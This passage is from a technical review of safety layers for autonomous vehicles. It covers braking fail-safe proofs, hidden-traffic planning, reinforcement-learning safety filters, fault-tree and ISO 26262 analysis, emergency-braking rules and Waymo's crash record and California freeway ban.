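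The team tested the method in simulations of everyday and critical urban traffic. Althoff said that the safety module prevented accidents, brought the vehicle to a safe stop in emergencies, and caused no "loss of performance in terms of driving behavior" (Technical University of Munich [TUM], 2020). This is encouraging, but it is the developers' own summary, and the simulations test the assumptions about other drivers only if some of the simulated drivers break them.

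Engineers must also decide how hard the vehicle should brake during an escape. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, use the same induction and describe this choice as a trade-off between comfort during an escape and the chance of needing one. They chose a deceleration of 4 m/s². From 15 m/s, stopping at that rate takes 3.75 seconds and 28 m, compared with 2 seconds and 15 m when braking at 7.5 m/s². The check has to cover the whole stop, during which a pedestrian walking at up to 2 m/s could move 7.5 m with the gentler braking but only 4 m with the harder braking. A gentler escape therefore has to stay clear of a larger region, so the check rejects more paths.

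### Traffic hidden from the sensors

The set $O_k(t)$ also has to include road users that no sensor can detect yet. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three Waymo collisions in which another vehicle hid the road user that the Waymo car then hit. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a car in October 2023 and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in February 2024. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a turning car in April 2024. The injuries were minor.

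Their planner calculates where hidden road users could be and how far they could move. It then builds a tree of possible speed profiles. It keeps a branch only if the branch is free of collisions when visible traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden area (the hope). The branch must also leave a fallback that works against everything that could happen (the preparation). Of the remaining branches, the planner chooses the one that performs best in the hopeful case. If none remains, the vehicle follows the fallback from the previous cycle.

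Planning for the likely case while preparing for the worst lets the vehicle drive less cautiously. If it had to choose a single path to suit every possible future, it might have to drive as if a hidden car were certain to appear. Instead, it can approach at a reasonable speed, provided it can still stop if a car appears.

The guarantee assumes perfect perception of everything in view. The reference design has a perception check to avoid this assumption, so the planner would still need such a check. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a margin of the visible area as hidden, but they have not built this yet. Their planner also chooses only speeds, so its fallback is to brake.

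### A last resort without a check

*AutoAgent0* (2026), by researchers from four American universities including UCLA and Stanford, gives a safety layer many more manoeuvres. The system adds a rule-based path check to a learned driving model. If the check rejects all the model's paths, a vision-language model uses the camera images to choose from a library of fifteen manoeuvres, including waiting, creeping forwards, swerving, reversing, changing lanes and making a three-point turn.

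Ordinary software then generates several versions of the chosen manoeuvre and checks each one. If none passes, the vision-language model receives the reasons and tries again, with at most three attempts in the main tests. If every attempt fails, the vehicle brakes.

This last step is weaker than a fail-safe trajectory. The paper acknowledges that braking as a last resort does not have to pass the check and lacks the assurance of a checked manoeuvre. The system looks for an alternative only after rejecting the model's paths, and by then there may not be one, whereas Pek and Althoff's method finds the fail-safe trajectory beforehand. AutoAgent0's check is also weaker because it compares a score for collision risk, progress and lane keeping with a threshold and does not cover every possible movement of other road users.

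The tests are still useful because they compare braking with a larger set of manoeuvres. The team used Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with unusual hazards, and the learned driving model SparseDriveV2.

| Configuration | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With path check and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With improved obstacle data as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
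| With the library of manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The extra manoeuvres let the system complete more routes but almost tripled collisions, from about 10 to about 29 on 200 routes (last two rows). The team explains that moving past a blockage is riskier than waiting behind it.

A larger safe set should keep a vehicle at least as safe only if the safety layer applies each manoeuvre from states where it works. Braking rarely takes a vehicle into unfamiliar space, so mistakes about that space do less harm. When the team replaced the obstacle data with the simulator's perfect data, the full system still had 0.110 collisions per route, more than twice as many as braking with imperfect data. Better perception alone would therefore not have removed the extra risk.

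The choice of manoeuvre also matters. When the system picked manoeuvres at random, it completed 73.0% of routes, slightly fewer than with braking, and had 0.210 collisions per route.

AutoAgent0 would be too slow for emergencies on a real road. The vision-language model typically took about 4.2 seconds to return a manoeuvre, and the simulator paused until it did. A car at 15 m/s would travel 63 m in that time. The system is better suited to helping a stopped vehicle get moving again, which a braking layer cannot do.

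### Whether a filter costs performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter, which prevents the mission layer from doing certain things, need not make the vehicle drive worse. The theorem concerns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that is learned by trial and reward.

Let $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$ be the set of actions after which the vehicle is certain to remain in the maximal safe set $S^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ takes the state $x$ and the proposed action $u$ and returns the action that the vehicle will perform. It has two properties:

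1. $\phi(x,u)$ is in $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$ for every proposed action $u$.
2. $\phi(x,u)=u$ whenever $u$ is already in $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$.

The filter therefore blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. The policy trains and later drives with this same filter in place.

Oh and colleagues prove that the vehicle then stays safe throughout training, even while the policy is still bad. Learning methods that normally converge still converge. The return is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return behind the filter also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return any safe policy could achieve.

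The last result follows from a short argument. Let $r$ be the reward for one step, $x'$ the next state and $\gamma<1$ the factor that reduces later rewards. The best return $V(x)$ behind the filter satisfies

$$V(x)=\max_{u}\Bigl\{r(x,\phi(x,u))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(x')\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The filter turns the set of all actions into exactly $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$. Choosing freely behind the filter therefore gives the same options as choosing from the safe actions directly:

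$$V(x)=\max_{u\in U_{\text{safe}}(x)}\Bigl\{r(x,u)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(x')\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

This second equation defines the best return for safe policies. It has only one solution when rewards are bounded, so the two best returns are equal.

The theorem assumes that:

- a perfect filter exists and does not change over time
- every training run starts in $S^*$
- the rewards are bounded
- the way the world responds to an action does not change over time

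The comparison is with the best safe policy, so a reckless policy might still earn more reward until it crashes.

The last assumption is a problem in traffic, because other drivers adapt to how a vehicle behaves. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the theorem to two players with opposing goals. They prove that if both players use perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe strategies, so neither player can gain by switching to another safe strategy. Their learned version beat eight other methods in a simulated game in which two four-legged robots each tried to cross the other's line. The result does not carry over to ordinary traffic, because drivers rarely have directly opposing goals and human drivers have no filter.

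### The experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a small simulated car. One task was to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls, and the other was to circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. They could not compute a perfect filter because the car's observations had at least 40 dimensions, so they trained neural networks to approximate one.

They used the networks in two filters. One estimated directly whether the car was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback for up to 100 steps, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. This second filter works much like a fail-safe trajectory, and its fallback can be a neural network because the simulation checks the result.

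The simulating filter had no safety violations in five training runs of each task. The estimating filter had some, but fewer than either of the two standard learning methods that ran without a filter. With either filter, the final return was at least as high as with the standard methods. On the circle task, the simulating filter led to the highest return, probably because the policy spent less of its training crashing.

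These results support the theorem for simple tasks, but the conditions were favourable. The obstacles did not move, and the filter simulated the car with the same software that ran the experiment, whereas a real car has only an approximate model of itself and its surroundings. The car performed well even though every escape in the simulating filter ended in a stop, which shows that a filter can be good enough without being perfect.

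### Why a braking layer is not perfect

The reference design lacks both properties of a perfect filter. It lets through paths that hit a listed obstacle, and it blocks some safe paths, as the CARLA tests showed.

Even an ideal braking filter, which allows an action exactly when the vehicle can still brake in time afterwards, can rule out the best safe path. Oh and colleagues' argument applies to this filter too, with $S_{\text{brake}}$ in place of $S^*$. A policy trained behind it can reach the best return among policies that always keep braking available, but it cannot learn a path that relies on steering when it is too late to brake.

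With the reference design's detection distance, a vehicle that may swerve can drive at 23.3 m/s if roadside sensors guarantee that the lane beside it is empty, while one that may only brake has to stay below 17.7 m/s. A 10 km journey takes 7.2 minutes at 23.3 m/s and 9.4 minutes at 17.7 m/s. At town speeds, where stopping takes less room than swerving, the difference is much smaller.

### Chattering

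The theorem also requires the policy to train with the filter it will use on the road already active. Engineers who attach a safety layer to an existing planner skip this step. The planner may then keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, and the vehicle switches back and forth between the planner's commands and the filter's, which engineers call chattering.

Nyberg and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car approaching the top of a hill. Its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m, and a stationary car may be hidden beyond that. The planner's target speed is 15 m/s, but with a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car can stop within 15 m only if it is travelling at about 11.3 m/s or less.

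| Planner | Hidden car present | Road empty |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden traffic | Cannot stop in time | Keeps its speed |
| Same planner with a safety filter | Stops just in time | Brakes hard, then accelerates until the filter intervenes again |
| Plans for hidden traffic | Stops in time | Slows down early and smoothly |

The filter makes the first planner safe but unpleasant to ride with, and its sudden braking could endanger a car behind. The third planner includes the filter's requirement in its calculations, so the filter does not need to intervene. The test covers one lane and one scenario, but the cause of the sudden braking is general, because a planner that does not account for the filter will keep accelerating towards the filter's limit.

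Another remedy is to delay the return of control. In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a safety layer that takes over when enough of its recent checks have found a hazard. It hands control back only after a whole series of checks has found the mission layer's paths safe. In simulations with three learned driving systems, the safety layer prevented 64% of violations.

This reduces switching, but it also blocks some safe paths that a perfect filter would let through. ARGUS is also much larger than the reference design's safety layer. It searches a map for a route around stationary obstacles and adjusts the vehicle's speed to other traffic, so engineers would have to verify a small planner.

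Training the policy behind the filter avoids both drawbacks, but the policy may come to depend on the filter. An unsafe proposal carries no penalty in training if the filter always replaces it with a safe action. Zheng and colleagues warn of "skill degradation", in which the main controller never learns robust behaviour because the filter hides its mistakes. Oh and colleagues' theorem applies only to the policy and filter together. If the filter fails on the road, a policy trained behind it could be more dangerous than one that learned to avoid collisions by itself.

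It also makes the two layers harder to change separately. One filter can serve any number of policies, but if engineers change the filter, for example to allow for worse brakes, they may have to retrain the policy to keep its performance.

### When no action is safe

A perfect filter is defined only inside $S^*$. If a pedestrian steps out too close to the vehicle, every available action may lead to a collision, and the definition does not specify which one to take. The reference design still brakes in this case if the mission layer has missed the pedestrian.

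In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a filter that aims for the safe action closest to the policy's proposal. When no safe action exists, it aims for the action with the least predicted harm. In one test with a person standing nearby, a humanoid robot regained its balance after a light push and fell away from the person after a strong one. In a walking test, the robot kept clear of the protected area 99.95% of the time and retained 97% of the reward it earned without a filter.

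Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to the perfect version of this filter, but state that the theorem guarantees nothing about the learned version. They also criticise filters that always choose the smallest correction, because the action closest to the proposal may be poor in the long run. This matters most for a policy that was not trained with the filter in place, because one that was can learn to propose the better safe action itself, which the filter will leave unchanged.

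Choosing the least harmful action is harder for a car than for this robot, which only had to protect one marked area. A car may have to choose between hitting a deer and swerving towards another vehicle. To make that choice, its safety layer would need the same scale for comparing harms as a planner that looks for the best path. A layer that can only brake does not need this scale, because it has no alternatives to compare.

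## What can be claimed for the whole vehicle

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. Developers write one to convince regulators, insurers and their own managers that the vehicle should be on the road. Its conclusion has to hold for the whole vehicle, but the braking proof covers only one kind of fault, so a safety case that relies on the proof needs other arguments for everything else that could cause a crash.

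### The fault tree

Engineers often start from a fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and, below it, the faults that could lead to it. An OR gate joins faults that can each cause the accident alone, and an AND gate joins faults that cause it only in combination.

Bansal and colleagues drew a fault tree for the reference design, and in 2026 they generalised it by giving each fault a probability of spreading to the next component. In the simplest version, every fault spreads. Let $M$ mean that the mission layer misses an obstacle, $S$ that the safety layer fails to respond, and $B$ that something unrelated to obstacle detection is faulty, such as lane detection. Without a safety layer, the vehicle behaves unsafely if

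$$B\vee M,$$

and with one, it behaves unsafely if

$$B\vee(M\wedge S).$$

The safety layer adds an AND gate under one branch and leaves the other unchanged. Bansal and colleagues also assume that $S$ never happens while the safety layer operates within its proved conditions, which removes the branch with the AND gate.

A real vehicle has many faults of type $B$, and some missed obstacles fall outside the proved conditions. Written out in more detail, the branches look like this:

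| Fault | Can it still lead to a collision? |
|---|---|
| The mission layer misses a stationary obstacle, and all the proof's conditions hold | No |
| It misses an obstacle that is moving towards the vehicle | Yes |
| It misses an obstacle that is too low, too narrow or hidden until the last moment | Yes |
| It lists an obstacle but predicts its movement wrongly, as in Tempe | Yes |
| It lists an obstacle and plans a path into it | Yes |
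| It plans a good path, but the vehicle runs wide | Yes |
| The LiDAR or the brakes fail | Yes |
| The safety layer brakes needlessly in front of other traffic | Yes, and only because there is a safety layer |

In the second and third rows, the safety layer may still brake early enough to help, but nobody has proved that it will.

### Ten dangerous faults

The tree does not show how often each fault occurs, and the value of the safety layer depends on that. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a vehicle would have ten dangerous faults over some long distance. Six are missed obstacles, three are bad paths and one is a control fault. A safety layer that catches 99% of the missed obstacles leaves

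$$6\times 0.01+3+1=4.06.$$

| What the safety layer catches | Dangerous faults left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| 90% of missed obstacles | 4.6 |
| 99% of missed obstacles | 4.06 |
| All missed obstacles | 4 |
| 99% of missed obstacles and half of the bad paths | 2.56 |

Even a perfect detector leaves a total of 4 faults. Improving the detector from 99% to 100% removes 0.06 faults, while a path check that catches half of the bad paths removes 1.5, or 25 times as many.

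Even 4.06 is a best case for the braking layer, because it assumes that all six missed obstacles meet the conditions of the proof. If two of them were moving towards the vehicle, the guarantee would cover only four, and the total left without a guarantee would be about 6. Neither total includes any crashes caused by needless braking.

The share of dangerous faults that are missed obstacles is unknown. In the group's survey of four fatal crashes, the system had failed to detect a large object in three. Even if those four were a random sample, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 19% to 99%. A perfect detector might then leave anywhere from 1% to 81% of the dangerous faults in place.

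### An honest claim

The claim that the car cannot collide is therefore false for the reference design. The narrower claim that it cannot hit a stationary obstacle is also false, because the safety layer ignores obstacles that the mission layer has listed.

A defensible claim needs numbers that suit a real car. The published speed limit of 17.7 m/s assumes a delay of 10 milliseconds and measures distance from the LiDAR. With a delay of 0.15 seconds, enough for the slowest measured processing and one turn of the LiDAR, and with the sensor 2 m behind the front bumper, the same formula gives 15.8 m/s. The claim would then read:

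At speeds up to 15.8 m/s (57 km/h), the vehicle will stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle that the mission layer has failed to list, provided the obstacle is at least 0.75 m tall and 0.37 m wide and is in clear view from 21.2 m away. This claim assumes that the air is clear, the LiDAR works, data passes between the layers on time and without loss, and the mission layer has no other fault. It also assumes that the brake command follows the LiDAR reading within 0.15 seconds and that the brakes deliver at least 7.5 m/s² until the vehicle stops.

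The minimum width follows from the simulated LiDAR, which takes a reading every 1° as it turns. At 21.2 m, neighbouring readings are 37 cm apart, so a narrower object could stand between them.

The claim does not yet cover the end of the stop. The proof treats detection as certain at every distance up to the maximum, but the detectability model requires a beam to hit the road in front of the obstacle. In the simulation, the lowest beam reached the road 3.9 m from the sensor. In the example above, the car would still be moving at about 5 m/s when it came that close to the obstacle. If the safety layer then stopped listing the obstacle, the decision rule would release the brakes. The claim therefore also requires either low-mounted sensors for short distances or a rule that keeps the brakes on until the car has stopped.

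Each condition also needs evidence, and for some of them there is very little:

| Condition | Evidence so far | What a safety case would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The safety layer detects the obstacle in time | A proof for ground removal and a small test on recorded drives | A proof, or much more testing, for the steps that group points into boxes |
| The vehicle keeps to the speed limit | A formula | A test with the limit switched on, since the simulations did not enforce it |
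| The air is clear | A rule of thumb for haze and fog | Measured ranges and a reliable fog detector |
| The command arrives within 0.15 s | Measured times | A limit that the software cannot exceed |
| The brakes deliver 7.5 m/s² | An assumed value | Measurements on wet roads and with worn brakes |
| The mission layer has no other fault | None | Separate arguments for prediction, planning and control |

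Bansal and colleagues argue that a guarantee limited to stationary obstacles also applies directly to highways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic, because an obstacle moving away only adds to the room for stopping. This holds for a car that stays ahead in the same lane, but not for one that changes lanes. Suppose a car the mission layer has missed pulls in 10 m ahead at 8 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s². It stops after another 4 m, which gives the vehicle behind 14 m to stop, but from 15.8 m/s (57 km/h) that vehicle needs 19 m. The group's 2026 version only releases the throttle for a missed car in the next lane, so it might not brake in time. Most highways also require speeds above 57 km/h, so the vehicle would need a better LiDAR.

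### Splitting a requirement between planner and checker

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, has a procedure that seems well suited to this design. It rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well someone could still control it. The rating sets an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) for the requirement that prevents the hazard, from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Requirements that need no special safety measures are labeled QM, for ordinary quality management.

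Meeting level D is extremely hard for a large learned system, but the standard lets engineers split a requirement between two parts of the design. A level D requirement can become two level B requirements, or a C and an A, or a D and a QM. In the last case, a simple checker must meet level D, and engineers may develop the complex function under ordinary quality management (QM). A small safety layer could therefore make a mission layer full of neural networks acceptable.

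The split is valid only if each part can meet the original requirement alone. The parts must also be independent enough that a single cause cannot make both fail and a fault in one cannot spread to the other.

The safety layer can, within its conditions, meet the requirement "do not hit a stationary obstacle because perception missed it" alone, so engineers could give it level D and give the mission layer QM. It does nothing to meet the requirement "do not steer into an obstacle that is on the list", so that requirement cannot be split between the layers and the mission layer keeps level D. The mission layer also keeps level D for missed obstacles that move towards the vehicle, for the same reason.

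The relief therefore applies to particular requirements, not to the planner as a whole. In practice it may help very little, because the same software has to meet both the requirements that get the relief and those that don't. If one network detects stationary cars, moving cars and lanes, engineers have to develop all of it to the highest level that any of its requirements carries, unless they can show that the less critical parts cannot interfere with the rest.

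A path check would relieve the planner of more requirements, but the check would then have to meet them itself. A checker that can stop the car might also brake needlessly, and that hazard needs its own rating.

The same rules are a problem for the lane information in the group's 2026 version. Bansal and colleagues write that certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverified machine learning output, and they present their theorem as a way around this restriction. The theorem shows that lane information is harmless if a missed obstacle is the only fault. An assessor could still object that the lane estimate now determines whether a level D function brakes, so the estimate must meet level D too.

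### What the two layers share

Independence fails wherever both layers rely on the same part. Bansal and colleagues analyse one such case, in which a processing stage feeds the mission layer's obstacle detector and the safety layer uses its output too. Suppose that stage is faulty and the mission layer has missed an obstacle. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a missed obstacle leads to unsafe behaviour, and $f_3$ the probability that the faulty stage also misleads the safety layer. The probability of unsafe behaviour is then

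$$f_1f_3,$$

whereas it would be zero if the safety layer did not use that stage. With $f_1=0.2$ and $f_3=0.5$, one such case in ten ends badly. The team therefore prohibits the safety layer from using anything that feeds the obstacle detector it is checking.

But the LiDAR feeds that detector, and the safety layer cannot work without it. The design avoids the contradiction by assuming that sensors never fail. Several other shared parts depend on similar assumptions:

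| Shared part | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| LiDAR | Both layers lose the same obstacle, so their lists agree and no alarm follows |
| Speed and position estimates | The vehicle drives too fast for its detection distance |
| Planned path | The collision test looks for the vehicle in the wrong place |
| Brakes | The override has no effect |
| Computer and data links | The safety layer compares its detections with an old list |

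A speed reading that is 10% too low would let the car in the example drive at 17.6 m/s when it should keep to 15.8. It would then hit an obstacle at about 8 m/s.

Bansal and colleagues describe a collision test that places the vehicle's future position on the path the mission layer has planned. A test meant to catch the mission layer's mistakes therefore takes part of its input from that layer. This is fairly harmless because the test uses wide circles, so a path that is wrong by one lane rarely changes the result. A narrower test would cause fewer needless stops but depend more on the path being right.

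An old list is more dangerous. If the mission layer freezes just after listing a parked car, that car stays on the mission layer's last list, so the comparison keeps passing while the vehicle drives on. Bansal and colleagues rule this out by assuming that shared data are always fresh. A real safety layer would have to check the age of each list and brake if the list was too old.

Sending information from the safety layer to the planner is much less risky. In the 2026 design, when the mission layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the violated constraint, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and requests another action. If the new action passes the check, the vehicle carries it out; otherwise the safety layer brakes. A bad reply from the planner cannot weaken the guarantee, because every action the vehicle carries out has either passed the check or come from the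 safety layer. In a test with the nuPlan simulator, the vehicle finished 29 of 39 routes that had a missed obstacle in its lane, because the planner could change lanes before braking became necessary.

### Is one mission layer enough?

Aircraft and other critical machines often carry several copies of the same computer. The reference design has a single mission layer, and whether that is enough depends on the kind of fault.

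As Bansal and colleagues point out, running a second copy of a detector does not protect against faults in the algorithm, because every copy has them. If one network misses a white trailer, an identical network given the same image will miss it too. A different, simpler detector is far more useful against missed obstacles than a second copy.

Copies of the mission layer protect against a different problem, a computer that stops working. If the only mission layer fails, the safety layer can brake, but nothing steers the car. At 15 m/s, the car needs 15 m to stop. If its wheels point straight ahead in a bend of 100 m radius, it drifts 1.1 m off its line in that distance. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has only 0.85 m on each side, so it would leave the lane. Locking the steering at its last angle would help in a steady bend but not where the road changes direction.

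The car would also stay where it stopped. Suppose a mission computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and a company runs 3,000 cars for ten hours a day. An average of three cars would stop in the road every day. With a second copy of the mission software on separate hardware, the car could drive for another minute and park. If the two computers fail independently, the second would fail during that minute only about once in 600,000 cases. But a software bug that crashes one copy could also crash the other.

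One copy of the mission layer is therefore enough for a vehicle that only has to stop. A vehicle that has to reach a safe place needs a second system that can drive, though it could be much simpler than the mission layer.

### What standards and regulators ask for

*Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. A network that misses an unusual truck has usually not malfunctioned, since the same input would produce the same result. Most of the faults that the braking layer targets therefore fall under ISO 21448, published in 2022. Developers who follow it search for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the known risks, and argue that the unknown ones are acceptably rare. The braking proof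 helps with this because it covers missed obstacles whatever the cause, including causes nobody has thought of.

UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition dates from 2023, requires a safety case for the complete autonomous vehicle. Developers must state their claims, support them with evidence, and keep checking them once the vehicle is in use. The table of conditions above is the kind of material that belongs in a safety case. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and, like the two ISO standards, is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

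Governments are more specific about automatic emergency braking, the closest equivalent to the braking layer in ordinary cars. In 2024, NHTSA adopted FMVSS 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on light vehicles, including braking for pedestrians. According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the brakes must apply at any forward speed above 6.2 mph (10 km/h) when a collision with a pedestrian or the vehicle in front is imminent. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended the rule that November, mainly to clarify the warning signals and correct an error in one of the pedestrian tests.

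The rule's future is uncertain. In *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, Harris, Cheatum and Brown reported in April 2026 that the deadline of 1 September 2029 still stood. But a lawsuit was on hold, NHTSA was preparing a proposal to change the rule, and carmakers did not know what its final form would be.

The rule's tests include moving cars and people crossing the road, but only at the speeds and positions that the testers choose. The braking proof applies only to stationary obstacles, at any speed up to the limit. The rule also applies whether or not other software has detected the obstacle, so a safety layer that does not act on obstacles the software has already listed could not satisfy the rule alone.

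UN rules, which apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, set requirements for the whole system. UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, at first up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. It requires the system to cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A driver cutting in and a planner choosing a bad path are both foreseeable, so the braking claim would support only a small part of the case for approval. UN regulators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case and reports from vehicles in use, and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026.

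### Waymo's record and the freeway closure

Another kind of evidence is crash data from driverless cars, and Waymo has by far the most. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

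The company's own comparison includes crashes from every cause, which no proof in this field can cover. The size of the difference depends on which human drivers and roads count as comparable, but 82% leaves a lot of room for error. The evidence about deaths is weaker. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles, so about three would be expected over the distance covered, too few for a firm comparison.

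The figure also cannot show how much any one component contributes, because it measures the combined effect of the learned driving model, the layer that checks its paths, the maps, the remote staff and the choice of where to drive. A company that copied Waymo's path check but used a different mission layer could not expect the same result. The figure also does not support the reference design, which has been tested only in simulation and on recorded data.

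In the same month, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the ban came after three of them "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101 on 5 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) adds that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered work zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed the company's permit on 11 November and called its freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety".

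Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. The company had offered it in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The Californian restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

It is unclear from the reports why the cars entered the closure. The software might have missed the cones, or it might have detected them and still planned a path between them. These faults belong to different branches of the fault tree, and only missed cones could trigger the reference design's safety layer. Even then, the simulated LiDAR might not detect the cones. Cones on American freeways are at least 71 cm tall but only a few centimetres wide at the top, and at 20 m the sensor's readings are 35 cm apart. A car can also enter a closed lane and meet no obstacle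 until it reaches the people working there.

Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so these incidents add nothing to the injury-crash figures. A crash rate averaged over 270 million miles can be low even when the cars handle a rare situation badly. The regulator acted before that situation had injured anyone.

If a company recorded every override in its fleet, engineers could check whether each obstacle was real and simulate what the mission layer would have done without the override. They could then calculate, per million miles, how many collisions the safety layer prevented and how many needless stops it caused. Neither the braking proof nor Waymo's published record includes these figures.
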